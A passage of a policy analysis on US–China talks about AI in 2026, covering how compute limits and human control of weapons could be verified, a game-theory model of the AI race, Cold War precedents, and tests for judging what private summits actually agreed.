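| Chip registry and location signals | Unregistered chips and forged replies | Near term |
| Power patterns of individual chips | Training hidden in the reference recording | Laboratory test |
| Proof that a log of training is accurate | Work on undeclared chips | Needs research |
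| Meters built into chips | Older chips and skilled tampering | Needs research |

The methods that a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in controls, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. Because American companies design most of the leading chips, Beijing would have reason to fear a hidden back door in these controls, and Washington would have the same fear about Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could instead examine separate monitoring devices together and attach them to existing chips. They expect governments to be able to evade both the built-in controls and the separate devices until research advances considerably.

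Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about an early agreement, because inspectors with enough access often do not need advanced technology. The obstacle would then be political. Trump does not want to open up American AI, and there is no sign that China would admit American inspectors to its data centres.

Verification also gets harder over time. Better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so the governments would have to keep lowering any limit on computing to cover the same danger. As the limit fell, a banned training run could fit into a smaller site, which satellites and utility records are less likely to reveal.

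### Why human control is harder to check

A large training run needs buildings, chips and electricity that an inspector could check, but human control of a weapon depends on procedure and software, which leave very little to inspect. A software update could let a drone that needed an operator's approval one day attack on its own the next. American inspectors at Votkinsk could identify a missile stage by imaging it, but an image of a drone doesn't show whether a person will choose its targets. A drone without a radio link would be suspicious, since nobody could approve its attacks from a distance, but the presence of a link proves little because the drone may also be able to attack without it.

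Inspectors would learn more from reading the software. But neither military is likely to show a rival how its weapons recognise targets, since the rival could use that knowledge to deceive them. Even the full code would not show whether the officer who approves an attack has time to think about it. That depends on her training, the size of her staff and the pace of the battle, none of which an inspector can see in peacetime.

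The methods for checking training runs would not help much. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, whereas a targeting program might run on one chip inside the weapon. Nuclear command systems are few and fixed by comparison, but they are among either country's most closely guarded secrets.

Records made during an attack are a more promising source of evidence. Two arms control researchers, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, suggested in 2013 that weapons should store what the operator saw and ordered in each engagement. The government would keep the record but give an international body a short code calculated from it. If another country later complained, the government could produce the record, and comparing it with the code would reveal any changes. This might settle the dispute if the original record was accurate and the government agreed to release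 it.

For now, self-interest is the main reason to expect either country to keep its promises on human control. That interest is strong for nuclear weapons, because no president wants a machine to start a nuclear war without his approval. It is weaker for drones. If a swarm must wait for human approval, an enemy can stop it by jamming its radio, so a commander who expects jamming has a reason to let the swarm act alone. Neither government has announced a penalty for commanders who do this.

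## Whether rivalry leaves room for rules

With so few means of inspection, a rule on AI would last only while both governments preferred keeping it to breaking it. Many people doubt that they would, arguing that AI may give the leading country such large military and economic advantages that neither will accept a limit while it fears falling behind. Even Dario Amodei, who wants AI companies to slow down, accepts part of this argument. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he warns that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects "will pull ahead".

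### What the two governments said in 2026

Trump gives much the same reason for his own policy. Earlier in November he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he didn't mind guardrails but opposed any rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He also said that China had no guardrails, which is wrong, because it has had binding rules since August 2023 for companies that offer generative AI to the public. But those rules mainly govern what the systems tell people, and they do not limit how capable a model may become.

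Reports of Trump's speech at the APEC summit in Shenzhen differ on whether he opposed "globalist" or "robust" regulation of AI. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* and VOA's report have "globalist", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* has "robust". An objection to robust regulation would also rule out any strict deal with Xi. "Globalist" is more likely, since it fits Washington's earlier refusal to let international bodies regulate AI. Xi wants such a body, and Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) reported that he promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at the previous year's APEC summit.

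Beijing also rejects a slowdown. Two days after Amodei's essay, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the American executives' proposal to a wish to keep dominating the market. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (2026) reported that Chinese AI experts rejected the idea again in early December. They wanted innovation to continue alongside safety measures and international cooperation.

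The Chinese suspicion has some basis. Amodei also wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", partly through tighter export controls, so he is asking China to support a slowdown that would leave it behind.

Americans have their own suspicions, particularly about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In April the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of copying American models on an industrial scale, and Beijing rejected the charge. Companies routinely distill their own models, so the dispute is about permission. An official who believes these accusations will worry that Chinese experts would use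 safety talks to help copy American models.

Some evidence suggests that rivalry does leave room for rules. Trump told Fox News after meeting Xi that both men favoured moderate safety rules. *Trump: Xi und ich sind für moderate KI-Regulierung* (Shakil, Martinez and Rozen, 2026) also reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. According to HuffPost Greece, Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed guardrails were a good thing, "at least on a minimal basis", but when the interviewer asked what that meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions. China's foreign ministry also recorded Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence", which Xinhua's account of the meeting left out. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the ministry described no specific safety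 mechanism.

Chinese leaders have warned of the dangers too. In June Premier Li Qiang spoke of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that in September China's internet regulator updated its safety framework, which calls for monitoring whether AI could develop beyond human control. These statements required nothing of either government, but they suggest that both see some danger in the technology itself as well as in losing the race.

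### How chips became part of the argument

American policy on chips has both loosened and tightened within a year. In December 2025, after the Busan summit, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), conditions that followed in January capped sales to China at half the quantity sold to American customers, required a laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and placed a 25 percent tariff on those passing through the United States. Trump never approved Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

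Beijing then limited imports of the H200 to encourage companies to use Chinese chips. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter ending on 25 October, but on 17 November it said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping them. By then about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland.

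This episode doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the race argument, because a government that cared only about catching up quickly would have taken the chips. Beijing apparently worried more about depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off. An offer of older chips therefore might not win many concessions from China in a safety negotiation.

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power they cannot buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers will need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*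 (2026) puts that amount at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. At the training speeds assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take almost 13 months to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is well below what a company needs to train a frontier model quickly.

Officials will consider licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the rule is not a ban. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report on the chips' use.

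Export controls are officially outside the AI talks, but the two subjects overlap. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports the Commerce Department's statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed the work. Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, also heads the Treasury, so his own department helped write the restrictions China most resents. Chinese officials have good reason to raise chips with him, and he is better placed to bargain over them than Commerce's formal role implies.

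Washington has once suspended an export control as part of a trade bargain, though not for AI safety. The "affiliates rule" extends the restrictions on blacklisted firms to any company they own at least half of. The Commerce Department suspended it for a year after the 2025 trade talks, in which China agreed to suspend new controls on rare earths (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). American factories needed rare earths at once. A promise about AI safety is worth less in such a bargain because Washington could not easily check it.

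China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures to the November rule without saying what they would be, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Xi still met Trump and proposed closer coordination on AI, but the dispute may yet affect what they can agree on. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, the public can comment on the rule until 19 January, and the 90 days for existing data centres run out in mid-February.

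### The race as a game

A simple game shows when fear of falling behind rules out restraint. Each country either restrains its AI development or races. In the table, the first number in each cell is the value to the United States and the second is the value to China. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
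| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better either way. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, even though each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that a country racing alone is likely to cause a serious accident, which reduces its payoff from 4 to 2. Each country's best response then depends on what the other does. Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China showing restraint.

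- Restraining is worth 3 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 3*p*.
- Racing is worth 2 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*.

Restraint is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, or when *p* is above one half. At 40 percent confidence, restraint is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so the United States races. At 60 percent, restraint is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6, so it restrains. With the original payoff of 4, racing is worth 1 + 3*p*, which is 1 more than restraint at every level of confidence.

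The confidence a country needs depends on how attractive it is to race alone.

| Value of racing alone | Confidence needed before restraint is better |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 33% |
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 2.5 | More than 67% |
| 3 or more | No level is enough |

#### What talks could change

A dialogue could raise each side's confidence in the other. If American experts learned that Chinese laboratories were delaying dangerous models, their confidence might rise from 40 to 60 percent, which would change the best decision in the second version of the game. A dialogue could also change what each side thinks racing alone is worth. Specialists who compared notes on accidents might persuade a sceptical president that racing alone is worth 2 rather than 4. Trump probably starts near the higher figure, since in September he called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax".

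Talks alone cannot make the technology safer, remove the advantages of winning, or make a promise believable. Even in the second version, a country that secretly intends to race gets 2 if its rival restrains and 1 if its rival races, so it has a reason to promise restraint whatever it plans to do. The economist Robert Aumann made this point about games of the same kind in 1990. Each side therefore needs evidence that would be hard to fake, such as a delayed product or access for inspectors.

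Some kinds of openness could make matters worse. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI developers and found that the danger could increase when teams knew more about each other's capabilities. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. Officials would do better to exchange information about hazards and safeguards than about each country's progress.

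Amodei's case for a large lead amounts to changing a different number. Suppose the United States were so far ahead that restraining itself alone was worth 1.5 instead of 0, while racing alone was worth 2. Restraint would then be its better choice whether China raced or restrained itself. But Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. She argues that they often overrate China's advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use the extra power for computing. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American ones in 2025. If people in Washington never think the lead is large enough, widening it will not lead the United States to restrain itself.

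The game also assumes that the countries choose only once. When they face the same choice repeatedly, restraint can be better for each of them even with the original numbers. A country that breaks the rule gains 1 in that round, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If its rival then races in every later round, the country that broke the rule loses 2 each time, because it gets 1 instead of 3. Keeping the rule is better if each round has more than a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. This works only if each country can see what the other did. It also fails if one victory could settle the contest permanently, which some people in both countries expect from AI.

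### What the Cold War shows

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on nuclear limits while they feared each other far more than the United States and China fear each other now. In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement freezing the number of long-range missile launchers. Less than three weeks earlier, Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnamese harbours where Soviet supply ships docked.

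So fear of falling behind does not always prevent rules. The United States did not have a comfortable lead when it agreed to rules with the Soviet Union, which had more land-based long-range missiles by 1972.

But both agreements left much room for competition. The negotiators of 1963 could not agree on inspections for underground explosions. The United States wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty therefore left out underground tests, and both countries conducted more tests after it than before. The 1972 freeze covered launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each and added thousands of warheads by 1980.

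The test ban succeeded where the two sides shared a problem and could do without what they gave up. Radioactive fallout from atmospheric tests was contaminating milk in both countries, and their weapons laboratories could continue their work underground, so in terms of the game, testing in the atmosphere had become worth less than stopping. A limit on training frontier models would be a much larger sacrifice, since neither country has an obvious substitute for it.

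AI also differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make rules harder to agree.

- **Private developers.** Governments owned the warheads, but companies build most frontier models. ChinaTechNews' *The Complex Landscape of AI Development* (2026) reports the view that a slowdown would therefore require agreement among far more parties than the nuclear treaties did. China alone has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to figures from Bloomberg Intelligence in Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*.
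- **Civilian uses.** Freezing missile launchers did not make any hospital or factory less productive. The same model can help a programmer, a doctor and a hacker, so a limit on its abilities would have an economic cost even if no war ever came.
- **Counting.** Training runs are harder to check than missile silos. A limit on them would also need regular tightening as methods improved, whereas a warhead's power stays roughly the same.

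China refused to sign the 1963 test ban treaty, called it a fraud designed to protect the existing nuclear powers' monopoly, and tested its first bomb in October 1964. Chinese critics now say much the same about an AI slowdown. A government that is behind has more reason to accept a rule that prohibits conduct harmful to both countries than one that freezes their relative positions.

### Which subjects could come first

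The most promising subjects are those where both governments would gain from an agreement and would have to reveal little to reach it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm, and concludes that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable. The ranking below is a judgement that applies similar tests to four subjects that have come up around the summits. The middle two are close.

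| Rank | Subject | Shared interest | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Denying dangerous models to criminals and terrorists | High | Few, if the work concerns safeguards and threats |
| 2 | Testing methods | Moderate to high | Few for general procedures, many for detailed tests |
| 3 | Incident reports | High in an emergency, lower for minor events | Some, often at short notice |
| 4 | Limits on training | Low at present | Many |

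**Denying models to criminals and terrorists** comes first because neither government gains if a private group uses AI to make a biological weapon. ChinaTechNews cites an academic who sees support for curbing AI-enabled bioweapons but regards a general slowdown as zero-sum. Yet no text of the protocol that Bessent announced in May has appeared, and limits on open models would burden China more. The two governments could start with measures that burden both about equally, such as warning each other about particular criminal groups or requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers.

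Cooperation on **testing methods** depends less on trust than cooperation on the other subjects. Two laboratories can agree on how to run a test, record the result and repeat it without showing each other their models. Much of this work is already public, so an exchange reveals little if it leaves out detailed tests. Each side also benefits even if the other learns nothing, because better tests help it find faults in its own models.

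Incident reports could help more than testing talks in an emergency, but they reveal more. Officials can decide in advance which testing procedures to share, whereas after an accident they may have to describe a weakness before anyone has fixed it. Thorbecke favours direct channels between companies and researchers for sharing safety information. These would be quicker, since companies usually learn of a failure first. But a US company would want assurance from its government that sending an urgent technical warning to a Chinese competitor would not break export rules.

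**Limits on training** come last, because both governments reject slowing down and neither seems ready to admit a rival's inspectors. Specialists from the two countries could still research how to check a limit by testing monitoring devices together on ordinary chips, without either government promising to limit anything. If the two presidents later wanted a limit, they would not have to wait years for the tools to check it.

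A serious AI accident might make the United States and China want an agreement, by showing both that racing without one was worth less than they had thought. Even then, agreement could be slow. An American hydrogen bomb test in March 1954 spread fallout across the Pacific and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took more than nine years to sign a partial test ban.

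## How to judge talks held in private

Trump and Xi discuss AI behind closed doors, so outsiders have to judge the results from what each government publishes and what it does afterwards. They can apply four tests:

1. Do both governments report the same point?
2. Has the supposed commitment left traces, such as a text, a named office or an order to a ministry?
3. Did the promised step happen by the promised date?
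4. Does the outcome differ from what each country was already doing?

The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons and the AI dialogue that began in September 2026 do fairly well on these tests, but Bessent's rule on military AI has done badly so far.

### Compare the two accounts

A point that both governments publish is stronger evidence than one that a single official reports, because each government has accepted wording that the other can quote back. The White House and Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) both list the incident channel, but only Americans have reported the military rule, so the evidence for the rule is weaker.

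It also helps to compare different accounts from the same government. Xinhua published a report on the Shenzhen meeting in Chinese, and a shorter one in English less than three hours later. According to the Chinese report, Trump called for closer cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations on* (2026), the English report, leaves this out, so someone who read only that version would think Trump had not responded on AI. The Chinese report also uses a translation of Trump's term in his remarks, but the ordinary Chinese term for AI in Xi's.

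Neither version mentions military decisions or lists AI among the points agreed. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. If they publish it, a passage on AI in the plan would be better evidence than either president's remarks.

A claim that only one side makes should count as unconfirmed rather than false, because it may still turn out to be true. On the flight home from Beijing in May, Trump said that China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft. China's foreign ministry did not directly confirm the number when asked, according to Geopolitechs' *What Did the Trump–Xi Summit Actually Achieve?* (2026). But The Asia Group found that Chinese officials soon mentioned aircraft purchases themselves, along with an American commitment to keep supplying engines and parts. In late November a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, which helped meet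 the May pledge, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

### Look for traces

Carrying out a real commitment takes work, much of which is hard to hide for long. Officials draft a text, a ministry names the office in charge, someone pays for staff, and agencies or companies receive orders.

Talks held in private can be judged partly by whether they lead to an institution with a meeting date, participants and a next step. The Board of Trade, which the two governments announced after the Beijing summit, took six months to reach that point. Ng reported that, according to China's commerce ministry, the board had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and its working group on agriculture would meet soon. The protocol on powerful AI models that Bessent announced after the same summit has led to nothing comparable.

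There is little more public evidence of the incident channel. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A line that someone must answer at any hour needs a duty roster and a budget. Evidence of either would be a good sign, even if the governments kept the contact details secret.

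Some apparent results of private talks have other explanations. Washington's June restrictions on Anthropic's strongest models also shut out the Chinese government, so they were probably not an application of the protocol, though they could look like one. Offices that handle such talks can also disappear. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* reports that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post that helped lead it survived the change of administration.

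This test works better on the United States than on China. Congress publishes budgets and questions officials, companies challenge orders in court, and American officials leak. China's armed forces could receive a new instruction on AI without anyone outside hearing of it. Finding no traces in the United States is therefore more informative than finding none in China.

### Check the date

Bessent said in May that meetings on AI could begin within four to eight weeks, according to Quartz (2026). Counting from the end of the summit on 15 May, they would have begun by 10 July. The first session took place in New York on 20 September, about ten weeks after that date. In July the two governments had still not settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss, and one source told Quartz that China needed another month to choose its officials. If the governments had already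 agreed on a protocol, they would probably have settled at least the subject. But the session did take place, so the delay is better evidence of slow preparation than of bad faith.

A promise without a date can't be shown to have been broken, which is a reason to give it little credit. After Jake Sullivan met Wang Yi in August 2024, Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on* (2024) announced a second round of AI talks in its headline. But the Chinese statement set no date, and the round never took place. In September, the two sides also promised to sign a military memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", again without a date.

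Even a deadline can be reported in different ways. Both governments published a November deadline for the next AI exchange, while 聯合新聞網 reported an agreement to meet in the fourth quarter. A session in mid-December would miss the published deadline but fit the newspaper's version. To avoid switching to the looser version later, an observer should record the published wording when the promise is made and judge the outcome against it. It is still unclear whether the two sides held the session planned for 27 November. If they did, the dialogue met its first deadline.

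### Ask what changed

Governments sometimes announce existing policy as a new result. After the Beijing summit, Trump presented China's opposition to an Iranian nuclear weapon as a diplomatic success, but Salát points out that China had taken that position before. In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, but he had used almost the same words in Shanghai in July.

An outcome can be new for only one of the two countries. The Lima sentence added nothing to American policy, which had gone further since 2022, but China had never made such a statement in public. The incident channel would be new for both, because none of their existing lines is designed for AI. It is harder to judge whether Bessent's military rule would be new, because only its broadest wording might require either country's armed forces to change their plans.

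Applying this test requires looking up the policy in force the day before the summit. News reports rarely have room for that, which is one reason old positions are often mistaken for concessions.

### Why the accounts differ

After the Beijing summit, in what Salát describes as a regular pattern, Chinese officials kept to generalities and avoided mentioning concrete commitments, while the Americans gave details and stressed tangible results, or at least the potential for them.

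American officials need results that voters can recognise. George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng that it was easier to show progress on farm trade than on AI or chips, and a farm deal would also have helped Trump after his party's losses in the midterm elections. Trump's way of negotiating also makes the talks harder to judge. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Mulrenan (2026, *US presidency*) that Trump did not think the Beijing summit needed preparation and wanted to lead the conversation himself. Without a text that officials have agreed beforehand, each participant gives their own summary of what was said.

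The name "super intelligence" shows how a claim about private talks can become stronger in the retelling. According to Mint, Trump wrote after the Washington talks that Xi "seemed to like" the term. The White House then presented this as an agreement, which Beijing has not confirmed.

Beijing has reasons to leave commitments out of its public accounts. It can carry out an unpublished commitment slowly, or ask for something more in return. The Asia Group suggests this is why the Chinese accounts in May did not mention rare earths. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that in 2024 Beijing treated AI talks partly as a way to support the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, whereas Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. If so, Beijing also benefits from simply holding the talks, and its officials have less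 need to announce what the two sides discussed.

The tendency of Americans to exaggerate and Chinese officials to conceal has exceptions. Xinhua made the sweeping claim that the international community had welcomed the new definition of the relationship, and the White House left Taiwan out of its account of the Beijing summit. It is safer to ask what each government gains from a particular claim or omission than to rely on the general pattern.

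### How the Beijing talks became a signed pact

Official statements at the time do not support some press reports that the Beijing summit produced a signed pact on AI. Bessent had spoken only of setting up a protocol. When asked about concrete progress on AI, Beijing replied in general terms about open and inclusive development, according to Geopolitechs. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) then left AI out, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Beijing confirmed only a dialogue.

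As Salát noted, the two sides signed nothing at the summit on any subject. The word "protocol" probably caused some of the confusion. Someone who reads "we will set up a protocol" as "we have signed a protocol" wrongly assumes that a finished text exists and that both sides signed it. This mistake is easy to check for, because a signed agreement has signatories and nobody had named any.

Smaller exaggerations are more common and harder to notice. After Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported, citing the Chinese readout, that both sides had pledged greater cooperation on AI. In the readout, Xi calls for coordination on safety, and Trump calls for cooperation on super intelligence. Each man was making his own proposal, and they may have meant different kinds of cooperation. An automatically generated summary attached to the September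 article in Mint went further and said that both leaders had agreed that AI should remain under human control. The passages on AI that the two governments published after that summit contain no such agreement.

### Could the important part be secret?

These tests rely on public evidence, but governments have sometimes kept the most important part of a bargain secret. The best-known of these secret terms helped end the Cuban missile crisis.

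On the evening of 27 October 1962, Robert Kennedy, the US attorney general and the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Kennedy said the United States would remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey within four or five months if Moscow kept the promise secret. The next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw his missiles from Cuba. The only public promise he received in return was that the United States would not invade the island. When Dobrynin brought a letter from Khrushchev recording the arrangement, Robert Kennedy gave it back because he did not want a written record.

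Only a few of President Kennedy's advisers knew of the deal over Turkey. In February 1963 McNamara, the defence secretary, told Congress there had been no deal. Theodore Sorensen, the president's former speechwriter, admitted in 1989 that he had edited Robert Kennedy's memoir to hide how explicit the promise was.

An observer who compared the two governments' accounts in late 1962 would have wrongly concluded that there was no such promise. But the governments could not hide the removal of the missiles from Turkey, which American crews finished by late April 1963. The administration explained that the missiles were obsolete and that submarines would replace them, which was plausible and partly true.

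Salát suggests looking for the same kind of evidence today. He wrote that if Washington retreated on a planned arms package for Taiwan in the months after the Beijing summit, that could point to a deal behind the scenes, though it would not prove one. Glaser expected Washington to delay approval of arms sales until after Xi's September visit but not for much longer, and a government might do that simply to avoid spoiling a summit. A long, unexplained retreat would therefore be better evidence of a deal than a short delay.

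A secret commitment on AI is more plausible when few people need to know about it. Kennedy needed to make only one decision, and a small number of crews could carry it out without knowing the reason. A rule that humans must take part in military decisions would be hard to keep secret, because commanders, programmers and weapons companies in both countries would have to know about it and follow it for many years. A few officials could much more easily hide a private arrangement to warn each other of AI accidents, so public silence about the incident channel is weaker evidence that none exists.

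Secrecy also makes a promise less durable, because a later president cannot follow a rule on AI that nobody has told him about. This problem did not arise for Kennedy, who kept his secret promise within six months, while he was still in office.

### How far silence should lower belief

A short calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much weight to give to silence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a summit produced a secret commitment on AI. If it did, the chance that no trace appears within six months is 30 percent. If it did not, the chance is 90 percent. The other 10 percent allows for false signs, such as a mistaken leak or a policy change that happened for another reason.

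Now imagine 100 such summits. Twenty produce a secret commitment, and 6 of those leave no trace. Eighty produce none, and 72 of those leave no trace. That makes 78 silent cases, of which only 6 involve a commitment:

6 ÷ (6 + 72) = 0.077, or about 8 percent.

Six months of silence should therefore lower the observer's estimated probability of a secret commitment from 20 percent to about 8 percent. A trace would instead raise it from 20 percent to about 64 percent, because 14 of the 22 summits that appear to leave one really involve a commitment.

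The result depends on where the observer starts and how easy the commitment is to hide.

| Starting belief | Chance of silence if a commitment exists | Chance of silence if none exists | Belief after six months of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 90% | 8% |
| 50% | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| 20% | 80% | 90% | 18% |

In the last row, an observer can learn almost nothing from silence, because a well-hidden commitment would usually look the same as no commitment. That row may fit an arrangement between a handful of officials, while the first row is closer to the case of a rule that thousands of people must follow.

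The calculation applies best to the protocol announced in May, since more than six months have passed without a text. It is not yet much use for the Shenzhen rule, which was only about two weeks old in early December. Another six months of silence would justify a smaller proportional cut in the figure, because a commitment that has stayed hidden for half a year is probably one that the governments are good at hiding.

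### The outcomes rated

The table rates the results of the summits and related official AI talks as of early December 2026. The six-rung scale runs from a subject coming up to commitments that each side can check. A rule that only one government has announced stays on the first rung, however ambitious, because the public record shows only that the subject came up.

| Outcome | Rung | Source of the claim | Did the other side confirm it? | What would move it up |
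|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, 2023: government talks on AI | 2 | Both governments | Yes | The Geneva meeting did |
| Geneva, 2024: one session of talks | 3, since lapsed | Both governments | Yes, with different accounts of the content | A rule that both published |
| Lima, 2024: human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | 4 | Both governments | Yes, in almost the same words | A text naming the steps that need a person |
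| Lima, 2024: care in developing military AI | 4, weakly | White House readout | Yes, but not in China's formal readout | Definitions of what care requires |
| Busan, 2025: AI as a field for cooperation | 1 | Chinese readout | No | A joint announcement of talks |
| Beijing, 2026: protocol on non-state actors | 1 | Bessent | No, only a dialogue | Both sides announcing talks on this subject |
| Beijing, 2026: dialogue between governments | 2 | Chinese foreign ministry, Bessent and Trump | Yes | The New York session did |
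| New York and Washington, 2026: AI dialogue | 3 | Both governments | Yes | A principle that both leaders endorse |
| Washington, 2026: incident channel | 2 | Both governments | Yes | Contact points, and a message sent and received |
| Shenzhen, 2026: AI always under human control | 1, close to 4 | Xi, in the Chinese readout | Not as an agreement, though Bessent has expressed a similar aim | The same principle in a White House statement |
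| Shenzhen, 2026: "joint guardrails" | 1 | Trump | No, though Xi called for coordination on safety | Both sides announcing talks on particular rules |
| Shenzhen, 2026: humans involved in military decisions | 1 | Bessent | No, but China has not denied it | A Chinese official repeating the rule |
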